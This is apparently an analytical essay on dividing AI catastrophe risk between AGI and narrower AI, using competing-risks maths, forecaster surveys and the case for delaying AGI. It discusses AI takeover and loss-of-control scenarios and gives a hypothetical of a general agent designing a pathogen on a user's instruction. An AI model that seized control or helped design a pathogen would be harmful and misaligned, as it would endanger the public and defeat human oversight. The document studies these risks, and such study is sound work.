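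A policy that made both AGI and narrower AI safer could also increase narrower AI's share of the remaining risk, if it did more to reduce the risk from AGI. When total risk is high, narrower AI could even become more likely to be the cause of a catastrophe than it was before the policy. Neither result would be a reason to oppose the policy.

### The break-even point

To cancel the gain, narrower AI has to become more dangerous in its own right. Suppose AGI risk falls from *G* to *G*′ while narrower AI risk rises from *N* to *N*′. The total stays the same if

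(1 − *G*′)(1 − *N*′) = (1 − *G*)(1 − *N*),

which rearranges to

*N*′ = 1 − (1 − *G*)(1 − *N*)/(1 − *G*′).

In the first example, *N*′ = 1 − 0.873/0.95 ≈ 8.1%. The risk from narrower AI would have to rise from 3% to 8.1%, an increase of 170%, to cancel the benefit of halving AGI risk. In terms of hazard rates, the hazard from narrower AI has to rise by as much as the hazard from AGI falls.

Smaller increases in *N* cancel part of the gain. If *N* rose to 5%, the total would be 9.75% instead of 7.85%, which would cancel about two-fifths of the gain.

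| AGI risk | Narrower AI risk at the start | Break-even level | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 5% | 3% | 8.1% | 2.7 times |
| Falls from 10% to 0% | 3% | 12.7% | 4.2 times |
| Falls from 10% to 5% | 10% | 14.7% | 1.5 times |
| Falls from 3% to 1.5% | 10% | 11.4% | 1.1 times |
| Falls from 90% to 45% | 30% | 87.3% | 2.9 times |

How much narrower AI would have to change to offset a reduction in AGI risk depends heavily on which risk is larger to begin with. Someone who thinks AGI accounts for most of the danger should expect an offset to require a dramatic change. Someone who thinks narrower AI accounts for most of it should expect a modest change to be enough, but also has less to gain from reducing AGI risk.

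The break-even formula compares two totals and doesn't show why *N* rose. Suppose narrower AI risk would have reached 8.1% regardless of any work on AGI. The total would then be 12.7% with the alignment work, the same as before it started, and 17.3% without it. The work would have been worth slightly less than it seemed, but it would be wrong to infer from the unchanged total that it had achieved nothing. An increase in narrower AI risk counts against work on AGI only if that work caused the increase, for example by drawing researchers away from biosecurity.

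### Shared causes

The same carelessness could produce both a misaligned AGI and a badly guarded biology model, in which case the risks aren't independent. *On competing risk and degradation processes* points out that the hazards then can't simply be added, and the total can only be bounded. For two risks, the total must lie between the larger risk and the sum of both. If the risks are 10% and 3%, the total is between 10% and 13%, so assuming independence can't make it wrong by much.

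It can make an estimate of a policy's effect badly wrong. Suppose governments and companies are equally likely to be careful, in which case *G* is 2% and *N* is 1%, or careless, in which case *G* is 18% and *N* is 5%. The averages are still 10% and 3%, and the total is 12.5%, almost the same as before. Halving AGI risk in both cases would reduce the total to 7.8%. Making sure that everyone was careful would reduce it to 3%, because care lowers both risks.

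Uncertainties about different risks can also have shared causes. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, a post, treats risks from AI and biology as independent. A reader objected that many uncertainties, such as whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, apply to several risks. The author replied that uncertainty about AI is probably unrelated to uncertainty about pandemics, but that is hard to defend because AI could cause a pandemic.

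A single number for *G* also doesn't show how little anyone knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes splitting an estimate into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A 25% estimate could come from an expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety, or from one who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and ignorant about the rest. The second expert's estimate could change a lot after one good experiment. If *G* falls from 10% to 5% because people have learned that alignment is easier than they feared, the world was safer all along, so it makes little sense to ask how the "reduction" affected the risk from narrower AI.

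### When AGI changes the other risks

AGI could make other dangers worse by helping terrorists, or reduce them by improving vaccines and fixing software. If it multiplied the hazard from narrower AI by *a*, the total hazard in a world with AGI would be *g* + *an*, compared with *n* in a world without it. In the first example, an AGI that halved the hazard from narrower AI would bring the total risk to 11.4% instead of 12.7%, and one that doubled it would bring the total risk to 15.3%. Without AGI, the total risk would be 3%.

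AGI lowers total risk only if it prevents more danger than it adds, which requires (1 − *a*)*n* to be greater than *g*. This is impossible in the first example, because AGI adds a 10% risk and even perfect protection could remove only a 3% one. If *G* were 1%, an AGI that halved the other hazard would reduce the total from 3% to about 2.5%, so AGI-specific risk would be negative.

It therefore matters how people reduce AGI risk. In a medical version of this problem, Koller and colleagues discuss how long people would live if nobody died of lung cancer. If a new chemotherapy cured the disease, other causes of death would be unaffected, but if everyone stopped smoking, heart disease would fall too. Better alignment is like the chemotherapy because it could make AGI safe without changing how people use biology models. A cap on large training runs is more like giving up smoking because it would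 also slow the growth of hacking ability in general models. But a cap that prevented AGI would also remove any protection AGI might have provided against the other risks, and one that only delayed AGI would leave people exposed to those risks for longer before they got that protection.

Setting *G* to zero is a counterfactual exercise, not a forecast. Demographers often do a similar calculation, estimating what would happen if one cause of death disappeared and every other death rate stayed the same. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, which does this for ten Latin American countries, includes the same caution about its results.

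### Catastrophes that aren't final

A competing-risks model stops at the first event, which suits extinction but not a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. The survivors would still face AGI, and perhaps further pandemics. For disasters that can repeat, it makes more sense to count them and add up the damage. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) borrow a model from insurance in which disasters arrive at random and each does a random amount of harm.

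In that model, one catastrophe does not pre-empt another. With the hazard rates from the first example, the expected number of catastrophes from narrower AI is 0.030 per period whether or not anyone makes AGI safer, so this kind of redistribution disappears. Expected losses also add up, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that they do so even when the causes are dependent. But each loss has to be estimated with the other dangers present, because a cyberattack during a pandemic may do more harm than the same attack in a normal year.

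A first catastrophe can also change the chance of a second. Medical statisticians handle this with an "illness-death" model, in which a patient can die directly or fall ill first and then die. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* contrasts this model with competing risks. Here, an AI-assisted pandemic could be the illness and AI takeover the death. If the pandemic had a 3% chance of happening and would raise the later risk of takeover from 10% to 20%, it would add about 0.3 percentage points to takeover risk. The risk might rise because frightened governments handed more decisions to AI, but it could also fall if the pandemic led governments to restrict AI.

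Sienicki and Sienicki identify another way that successfully reducing risk can look like failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a milder kind of catastrophe, which becomes permanent 1% of the time, and a 2% chance of a worse kind, which becomes permanent half the time. If the two kinds never coincide, existential risk is 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%. Halving the chance of the milder kind lowers this to 1.05%. But the proportion of catastrophes that become permanent rises from about 9% to 15%, because the worse kind now makes up more of the remaining chance of catastrophe.

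### A general agent with a biology model

Many disasters would need several causes at once. The encyclopedia entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change raising international tension and so setting off an AI race. Grey and Segerie expect most real AI risks to combine misuse, misalignment and systemic effects. In such cases, there is no single correct way to divide the risk among its causes.

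Suppose a person tells a general agent to design a pathogen, and the agent uses a specialised biology model to do it. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe from a designed pathogen is 1 in 10,000 with neither system, 2 in 10,000 with only the biology model, 3 in 10,000 with only the agent, and 6 in 10,000 with both.

| Question | Change in risk, per 10,000 | Risk attributed |
|---|---|---|
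| What if nobody had general agents? | 6 to 2 | 4 to the agent |
| What if nobody had biology models? | 6 to 3 | 3 to the biology model |
| What if nobody had either? | 6 to 1 | 5 to AI as a whole |

The agent accounts for two-thirds of the risk and the biology model for half, so their shares add up to more than the whole. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when a disease has several risk factors. Pardee Center's *Multiple Risk Factors* gives a formula for combining the fractions in simple cases: 1 − (1 − 2/3)(1 − 1/2) = 5/6, which matches the last row. Averaging over the order in which the two systems arrive would assign 3 to the agent and 2 to the biology model. These figures add up to 5, but they don't predict the effect of removing either system.

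How much of this risk is specific to AGI depends on what people would use instead. If the agent is an AGI, and the best agents short of AGI would bring the risk to 5 in 10,000, only 1 in 10,000 is specific to AGI. Comparing AGI with no agent at all would give 4 in 10,000. If the agent falls short of AGI, none of the risk is specific to AGI. Grey and Segerie's division classes the entire risk as misuse, because a person wanted the pathogen and the agent followed instructions.

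The agent may also be able to replace the biology model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes general models that design proteins with reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence that designs bound to five targets, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an earlier general model was already very good at reproducing published biological AI tools. If an agent could rebuild most of a withdrawn biology model, withdrawing it might lower the risk from 6 to only 5 in 10,000, rather than to 3. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the biology model needs to know this smaller reduction, which will keep shrinking as general agents improve.

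## What do forecasters expect with and without AGI?

The closest thing to a forecast of AI risk with and without AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel regularly since 2025. For the ninth survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute described two possible worlds in 2030. In the slow world, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the fast world, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, which is more than most definitions of AGI require.

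### A slow world and a fast one

Panellists estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, from AI directly and from any cause. The experts' medians for the two worlds come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The middle column comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and for it experts assumed nothing about the speed of progress.

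| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | No assumption | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | about 7% (inferred) | 10% | 15% |
| AI's share of the risk by 2100 | about 30% | about 50% (inferred) | 67% |

If the slow world stood for a world without AGI, the panel's experts would be attributing to AGI about 8 of the 10 percentage points of risk of mass death from AI in the fast world. The other 2 points would remain without AGI.

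But the slow world is a poor match for a world without AGI. It describes AI in 2030, and AGI could still arrive in 2045, so the 2% includes some risk from AGI. On the other hand, "capable assistant" understates even the agents of late 2026, which can work alone for days. If agents and biology models kept improving but nobody ever built AGI, the world would be more dangerous than if AI remained an assistant. The AGI-specific part of the risk could therefore be larger or smaller than 8 points.

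Many experts expect something between the two worlds. *Introducing LEAP* reported that in 2025 the average expert gave a 23% chance to a similar fast world by 2030 and 28% to a slow one, leaving 49% for something in between. A commenter disputed this summary of the survey, so the percentages may not mean quite what they appear to.

The 7% in the table is a rough inference, because the institute's summary gives no figure for total risk in the slow world. Dividing the 2% AI risk by AI's 30% share of total risk gives about 7%, but dividing one median by another doesn't always give the median total. For example, if three experts put AI risk at 1%, 2% and 10%, and total risk at 10%, 4% and 12%, the median AI risk is 2% and AI's median share is 50%. Dividing these gives 4%, but the median total is 10%.

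With that caveat, the formula for independent risks implies a risk of about 5% from causes other than AI in all three columns. The experts apparently don't expect AGI to do much to prevent other catastrophes. If they did, the total in the fast world would be lower.

They also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers outside AI were large in their own right. An expert who blames AI for any war in which armies use it will attribute a higher share of catastrophes to AI than one who doesn't, even if both expect the same wars.

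### Smaller disasters and other effects

The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if it happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035.

Panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate attacks. None of these causes requires AGI. The experts' 62% forecast for such an event is about 30 times their 2% forecast for a global catastrophe by 2050, but a global catastrophe would have to kill about 16 million times as many people.

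Forecasts of cybercrime depend much less on the speed of AI progress than forecasts of an AI catastrophe do. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects this to reach $46 billion in 2031 in the slow world and $70 billion in the fast one. The expected increase is therefore about half as large in the slow world as in the fast one, whereas the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is only a fifth as large.

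The forecasts of global catastrophe use a threshold of 10% of humanity killed, so they leave out political disasters that kill few people, including a permanent dictatorship that could be an existential catastrophe. In the fast world, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

Those forecasts also leave out the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the panel's next survey, which covered deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. The median expert expects 500,000 such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, a difference of 1.15 million. An extra 8-point risk of losing at least 800 million people amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths. Saving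 that many people from these three diseases would take about 56 years at 1.15 million a year. The comparison is crude because AI could also cure other diseases and a catastrophe could kill far more than 800 million people, but it suggests why people who accept the same forecasts can still disagree about AGI.

A different group of experts ranked emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophe in a November 2026 article in *One Earth*. According to Cremades (2026), five of the top 15 centre on AI. The use of AI in nuclear weapons systems came first, and the list also includes autonomous weapons without adequate oversight and AI in bioengineering arms races. AI takeover isn't on the list, but the ranking covered only emerging or neglected issues, so its absence doesn't mean the experts think it unlikely.

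### MIT's 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do in the next five years.

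The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest average severity, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. The experts thought cost-effective precautions would reduce the danger, but that five risks would stay above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

These figures are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is low. In this study, a catastrophe is an event that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A global catastrophe would involve about 800 times as many deaths, and a disaster could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone.

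The risks also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that a bioweapon made with AI could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The risks therefore can't be combined as if they were independent, which for 18 risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. The categories don't separate AGI from narrower AI. "Dangerous capabilities" includes both help for malicious people and harm from misaligned systems, so the 21.5% can't be assigned to either kind of AI.

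Even with a low threshold, the MIT experts' estimates are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. The median LEAP expert's answers imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The MIT experts gave a higher chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from just one of their 24 risks. The MIT survey's wider definition of harm probably explains part of the gap. Its figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP's are medians.

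The experts' views on responsibility may be more useful than their probability estimates. They thought developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, had the most responsibility for dealing with the risks, and that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a company that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit.

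The study treated developers of specialised AI as a separate group, and the experts did not give them the same primary responsibility. That is reasonable for cyberattacks, since attackers mostly use general models. It is less reasonable for biology, where universities build most of the specialised models and few of these have safeguards. Rules that followed the experts' overall ranking too closely could miss these biological models.

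### Takeover compared with other AI disasters

Some people have divided AI risk by cause instead of by type of AI. In 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He attributed 11 of the 20 percentage points to AI takeover and nine to other causes, such as a more destructive war.

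Christiano put the total chance of takeover at 22%, and he thought many people might survive one. He attributed 15 points of that to systems that humans build and the other seven to later systems that AI builds. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within the same ten years, with roughly half of that risk coming from something other than takeover.

Christiano's nine percentage points cover the ten years after something very like AGI arrives, so they are not an estimate of the risk from narrower AI. A war that broke out because AGI had upset the balance of power would not be a takeover, but it would still count as an AGI-specific risk if it would not have happened without AGI.

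By Christiano's estimates, preventing takeover would remove just over half of the risk that most people die. The critic of Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of misaligned takeover at 2.6% and the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by other routes at about 8%. By these estimates, preventing takeover would remove only about a quarter of existential risk from AI.

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The scenarios included takeover by a superintelligence, a more gradual loss of influence to AI systems, war and deliberate misuse. The researchers spread their probabilities widely, and no scenario dominated. These answers give each scenario's share of the total risk, so the absolute risk from a scenario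 also depends on how large the total is. If war and misuse together received 30%, for example, someone who put the total risk at 10% would put the risk from those two at 3%, while someone who put the total at 0.1% would put it at 0.03%.

Christiano's view has since become more urgent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as saying there is a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quote gives no probability, so it is hard to tell how far he has moved from his earlier 22%.

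### The 2022 tournament

The best-known attempt to settle such disagreements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 and covered risks from nuclear weapons, biology and AI, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters and experts on these risks, who worked in teams, debated one another and could win money for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

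*The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the organisers hoped experts and superforecasters would converge, but they didn't. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity, the medians were about 12% and 2%. Individual answers varied much more. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* puts the 5th percentile for extinction at about one in a million and the 95th at 37%.

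Superforecasters' records give limited reason to trust them more on AI, because those records come mostly from questions about politics and economics that are settled within a year or two. Their record on AI is worse. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave 8.6%, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

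Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. If superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk mainly because they expected slow progress, those estimates should now be higher. But some may have thought that even very capable AI would be easy to control, or that killing everyone would be too hard. Faster progress is little evidence against either view.

### Forecasts by AI models

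AI models can now forecast many short-term events as well as the best human forecasters. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models about the same kind of global catastrophe that the LEAP panel had considered. The models' median forecast was 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 19% for a catastrophe from any cause, about twice the experts' 5% and 10%. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

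The institute also asked each model to assume faster progress than it had forecast, with AI in six months reaching a level the model had given only a one in four chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, the models' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. The human experts' forecasts also linked faster progress with more danger.

These forecasts may partly repeat what people have written. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably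 repeat published estimates rather than reflect independent judgments.

When Kauk asked for the most likely primary cause, loss of control over AI made up 88% of the models' answers, and malicious use made up almost none. If those answers are right, nearly all existential risk from AI is specific to AGI. But if the models are repeating the literature, 241 answers provide little more evidence than one. More expensive models gave higher estimates, which simple copying wouldn't obviously produce, though price is only a rough guide to capability.

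### Why the figures differ so much

Much of the disagreement disappears when the estimates are sorted by what they measure.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| MIT experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or similar harm from dangerous capabilities | Five years | 21.5% (mean) |
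| LEAP experts | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 5% |
| Tournament experts | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament experts | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | No limit | 5% |

Even so, the experts in the tournament and on the LEAP panel gave quite different answers about the same threshold and date. The tournament's experts were more worried, even though it took place four years earlier, when AI was much weaker. The difference is probably due more to who took part than to anything that happened in between.

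People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers, attend events about them and answer surveys. Before hearing the speakers at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, the audience gave an average 50.5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2% in answer to a similar question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, but the event's organisers had also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and run their survey more than two years after the researchers' survey. Attendees at a 2026 summit on existential security gave a median of 25%, and critics of that survey also pointed to self-selection.

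Selection can also lower an estimate, because a computer scientist who thought AI would probably kill everyone might leave the field, and one who stayed might have reasons to believe otherwise. Surveying a broader group therefore reduces one kind of bias but doesn't necessarily produce the right answer.

The form of a question can matter more than who answers it. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in percentages gave a median probability of about 2% for human extinction from AI. Others answered in the form "one in X" after seeing the odds of various rare events, and their median was about one in 30 million. People without a firm view seem to anchor on the numbers they are shown. On a scale from 0% to 100%, 1% seems small, but it is far larger than most of the risks people think about. The examples of rare events could equally have made the second group's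 answers too low.

Forecasts can also be misread when their conditions are left out. Christiano's 20% applies only if people build powerful AI, but his numbers already account for efforts to prevent a takeover. He put the chance of takeover by systems that humans build at about 15%, and thought it would be about 50% without those efforts. He expects people to make them, so the 50% is not his forecast.

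A conditional forecast also doesn't necessarily measure cause and effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments are equally likely to be careful or careless. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if they are careful and 12% if they are careless, whatever the speed of AI progress. Progress has a 20% chance of being fast under careful governments and a 60% chance under careless ones. The risk is then 9.5% when progress is fast and 5.3% when it is slow. The difference arises because governments are more likely to be careless when progress is fast, not because speed itself adds to the risk.

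LEAP's experts suggested that fast progress raises risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. That is plausible, but their forecasts can't show how much of the gap between 2% and 10% it explains. A treaty that slowed AI down might reduce risk by less than 8 percentage points, or by more if it also made governments more careful in other ways. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, so good records on ordinary questions are little help here.

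### Is a probability the right kind of answer?

Some critics object to estimating such probabilities at all. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mockingly describes these estimates as making up a number when there are too many considerations to keep in mind. One of his examples is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The median LEAP expert gives only a 2% chance of a much less severe catastrophe over a period more than twice as long.

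Christiano said readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. He gave them to communicate his beliefs, not to report the output of a calibrated model. That seems a good enough reason to use numbers, since "a real possibility" could mean 1% to one reader and 40% to another, but a difference of a few points between two estimates this rough means almost nothing.

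Lohn objects, more constructively, that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines that someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A third of the visible sides have a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling one. But the three unseen sides could be anything, so the die could have anywhere from one to four stars.

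Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence that something will happen. The upper figure, Plausibility, is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. In the example, Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between them represents ignorance, which would shrink if someone turned the die over.

An analyst can also allow for doubts about an expert. Suppose an expert is 20% certain that AI will cause a catastrophe and 80% certain that it won't, but the analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable. Multiplying both figures by 0.3 leaves 6% certainty of catastrophe, 24% certainty of safety and 70% ignorance. Belief is then 6% and Plausibility is 76%. Lohn suggests that policymakers get such figures by asking separately how strong the evidence is for a disaster and how strong it is against one.

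This still involves guesswork, because someone has to choose the 30%. A government that learns the risk of catastrophe is between 6% and 76% also still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and any decision will implicitly treat some figure in that range as the right one.

Lohn's method is most useful for comparing kinds of AI, because experts are more ignorant about the risks of some kinds than others. He notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for people to collect statistics and work out how one event leads to another. Nobody has statistics on AI takeovers. Suppose that, for a cyber disaster, experts have 4.5% certainty that it will happen, 85.5% certainty that it won't, and 10% ignorance. For takeover, the figures are 0.5%, 9.5% and 90%. In both cases, the evidence against the disaster is 19 times as strong as the evidence for it, so an expert might put both probabilities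 at 5%. But Plausibility, which adds ignorance to the certainty that the disaster will happen, is 14.5% for the cyber disaster and 90.5% for takeover.

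## If AGI is delayed or prevented, does total risk fall or move elsewhere?

The experts on the LEAP panel think a catastrophe is less likely if AI progresses slowly. But nobody asked them about a deliberate delay, in which governments hold back AGI while biology models, coding agents and drones keep improving. During such a delay, people would live through extra years of every other danger, and they would still face the risk from AGI when it ended.

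### The offset argument

The first argument against delaying AGI is that delay adds years, and in each of them someone could start an epidemic or a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists this longer exposure among the ways a pause could backfire.

Engineers and investors who couldn't work on AGI would also move to other projects, which might include specialised models, agents just below any legal limit, or weapons. This work might get less oversight, since specialised biology models, for example, rarely have safeguards.

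During a delay, the world would go without whatever protection a safe AGI could have given it. Such a system might have repaired most of the world's software, found cures for new pathogens and helped governments avoid wars. If a ten-year delay did not make AGI any safer, people would still take the same risk when they built it, after ten more years of exposure to other dangers.

This is a serious argument, but some of the dangers it attributes to delay would exist anyway. The biology models and coding agents of 2026 exist whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2040. AGI would end the danger from them only if it was safe and people used it for protection, and it could easily make them more dangerous first. A system that can do nearly all cognitive work can also do a weapons designer's work, so ten years of progress in dangerous biology might take only two. Delay increases the other risks only if they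 would be lower with AGI, and they could instead be higher. LEAP's experts don't seem to expect much protection from AGI.

The effect of shifting effort to other AI projects depends on what those projects lack. Biology models are limited more by data than by computing power, so cheap chips wouldn't help them much, but more money for laboratory experiments might. Hacking ability comes mainly from general models, so limits on those models would slow its growth. Military work is more worrying. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work from companies to armed forces, which would be more secretive and more interested in destructive uses.

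The work could also move to another country. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the United States would slow China down too, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and the American models and algorithms they could copy or steal would be less advanced. This seems right for a short slowdown. But Raschka estimates that the best Chinese model is only about three months behind the best closed models, so in a long slowdown Chinese companies would soon have nothing left to copy and would have to make their own discoveries. They would keep progressing, though probably more slowly than before.

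Some of the protection people would forgo by delaying or preventing AGI doesn't require AGI. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and today's agents already find and fix software flaws. Other defences mostly take physical work and time. For example, a country that needs eight years to install air filtration in its schools and hospitals to protect people from an engineered virus would finish before AGI if it arrived in year ten, but not if it arrived in year three. Delay only helps if governments use the time, and many let their pandemic preparations lapse soon after COVID-19.

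### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that delay affects differently. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable situation and grows with the time spent there. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving to a new situation. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry, gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Taking twice as long over a transition doesn't generally double the risk, and may lower it if people use the time to prepare.

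Suppose that all dangers other than AGI add up to a background risk of 0.1% a year, and that a successful AGI would eliminate them. A ten-year delay then costs 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. If *p* is the transition risk without the delay and *p*′ is the transition risk with it, the delay lowers total risk only if

0.999¹⁰ × (1 − *p*′) > 1 − *p*.

If *p* is 10%, *p*′ has to be below about 9.1%, so ten years of alignment work would have to remove about a tenth of the risk. If *p* is 50%, *p*′ has to be below 49.5%, a cut of only half a percentage point. The required cut is smaller when AGI is more dangerous, because a background catastrophe makes no difference in the cases where AGI would have caused one anyway.

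The same reasoning gives the best length for a delay. Suppose AGI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The first year of waiting removes about one percentage point of risk, and each later year removes less than the one before. The delay should end when another year would add more background risk than the AGI risk it would remove.

| Background risk per year | Best delay | AGI risk at launch | Total risk, compared with 10% for an immediate launch |
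|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22 years | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.5% | 7.5 years | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| 1% | 1.4 years | 8.7% | 9.9% |

If the background risk is above about 1.2% a year, any delay makes things worse. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on this risk, which nobody knows well. It also depends on who decides. A government that fears defeat in a war might judge its own risk of destruction to be 1% a year even if humanity's risk of extinction is only 0.1%. By this calculation, it would launch AGI at a risk of 8.7%, while everyone else would want it to wait until the risk was below 1%.

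*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 student report, applied the distinction to Toby Ord's estimates. On those figures, natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage add only about 0.003% a year to existential risk. The report's guess was that a year of alignment research would cut AI risk by about one percentage point, roughly 300 times the risk those dangers add in a year. If they were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a very long time for AGI.

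But Ord put the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. Together these come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08% a year, so the 0.1% in the example is a reasonable reading of Ord's estimates. His estimates are for existential risks. A calculation for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would need higher figures for both AGI and everything else.

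One reader objected to the report's assumption of steady progress, arguing that moving from 2% risk to 1% probably takes much longer than moving from 50% to 49%. This is a good objection, so the calculation above lets AGI risk fall by a constant proportion. The reader also doubted that an aligned superintelligence would eliminate all other risks. If it eliminated only half of them, each year of delay would add half as much risk, which strengthens the case for longer delays.

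### If the background risk rises

The 2022 report treated synthetic biology as a step risk, but synthetic biology also has features of a continuing risk. The spread of a new design tool is a transition, and afterwards anyone who has the tool can use it every year. Progress in narrower AI could therefore raise the background risk while AGI is delayed.

Suppose the background risk is 0.1% in the first year of the delay, 0.2% in the second, and so on up to 1% in the tenth. The total background risk over the ten years would then be about 5.4% instead of 1%. To make up for this, the delay would have to cut AGI risk from 10% to below 4.9%, a reduction more than five times as large as the one needed when the background risk was constant.

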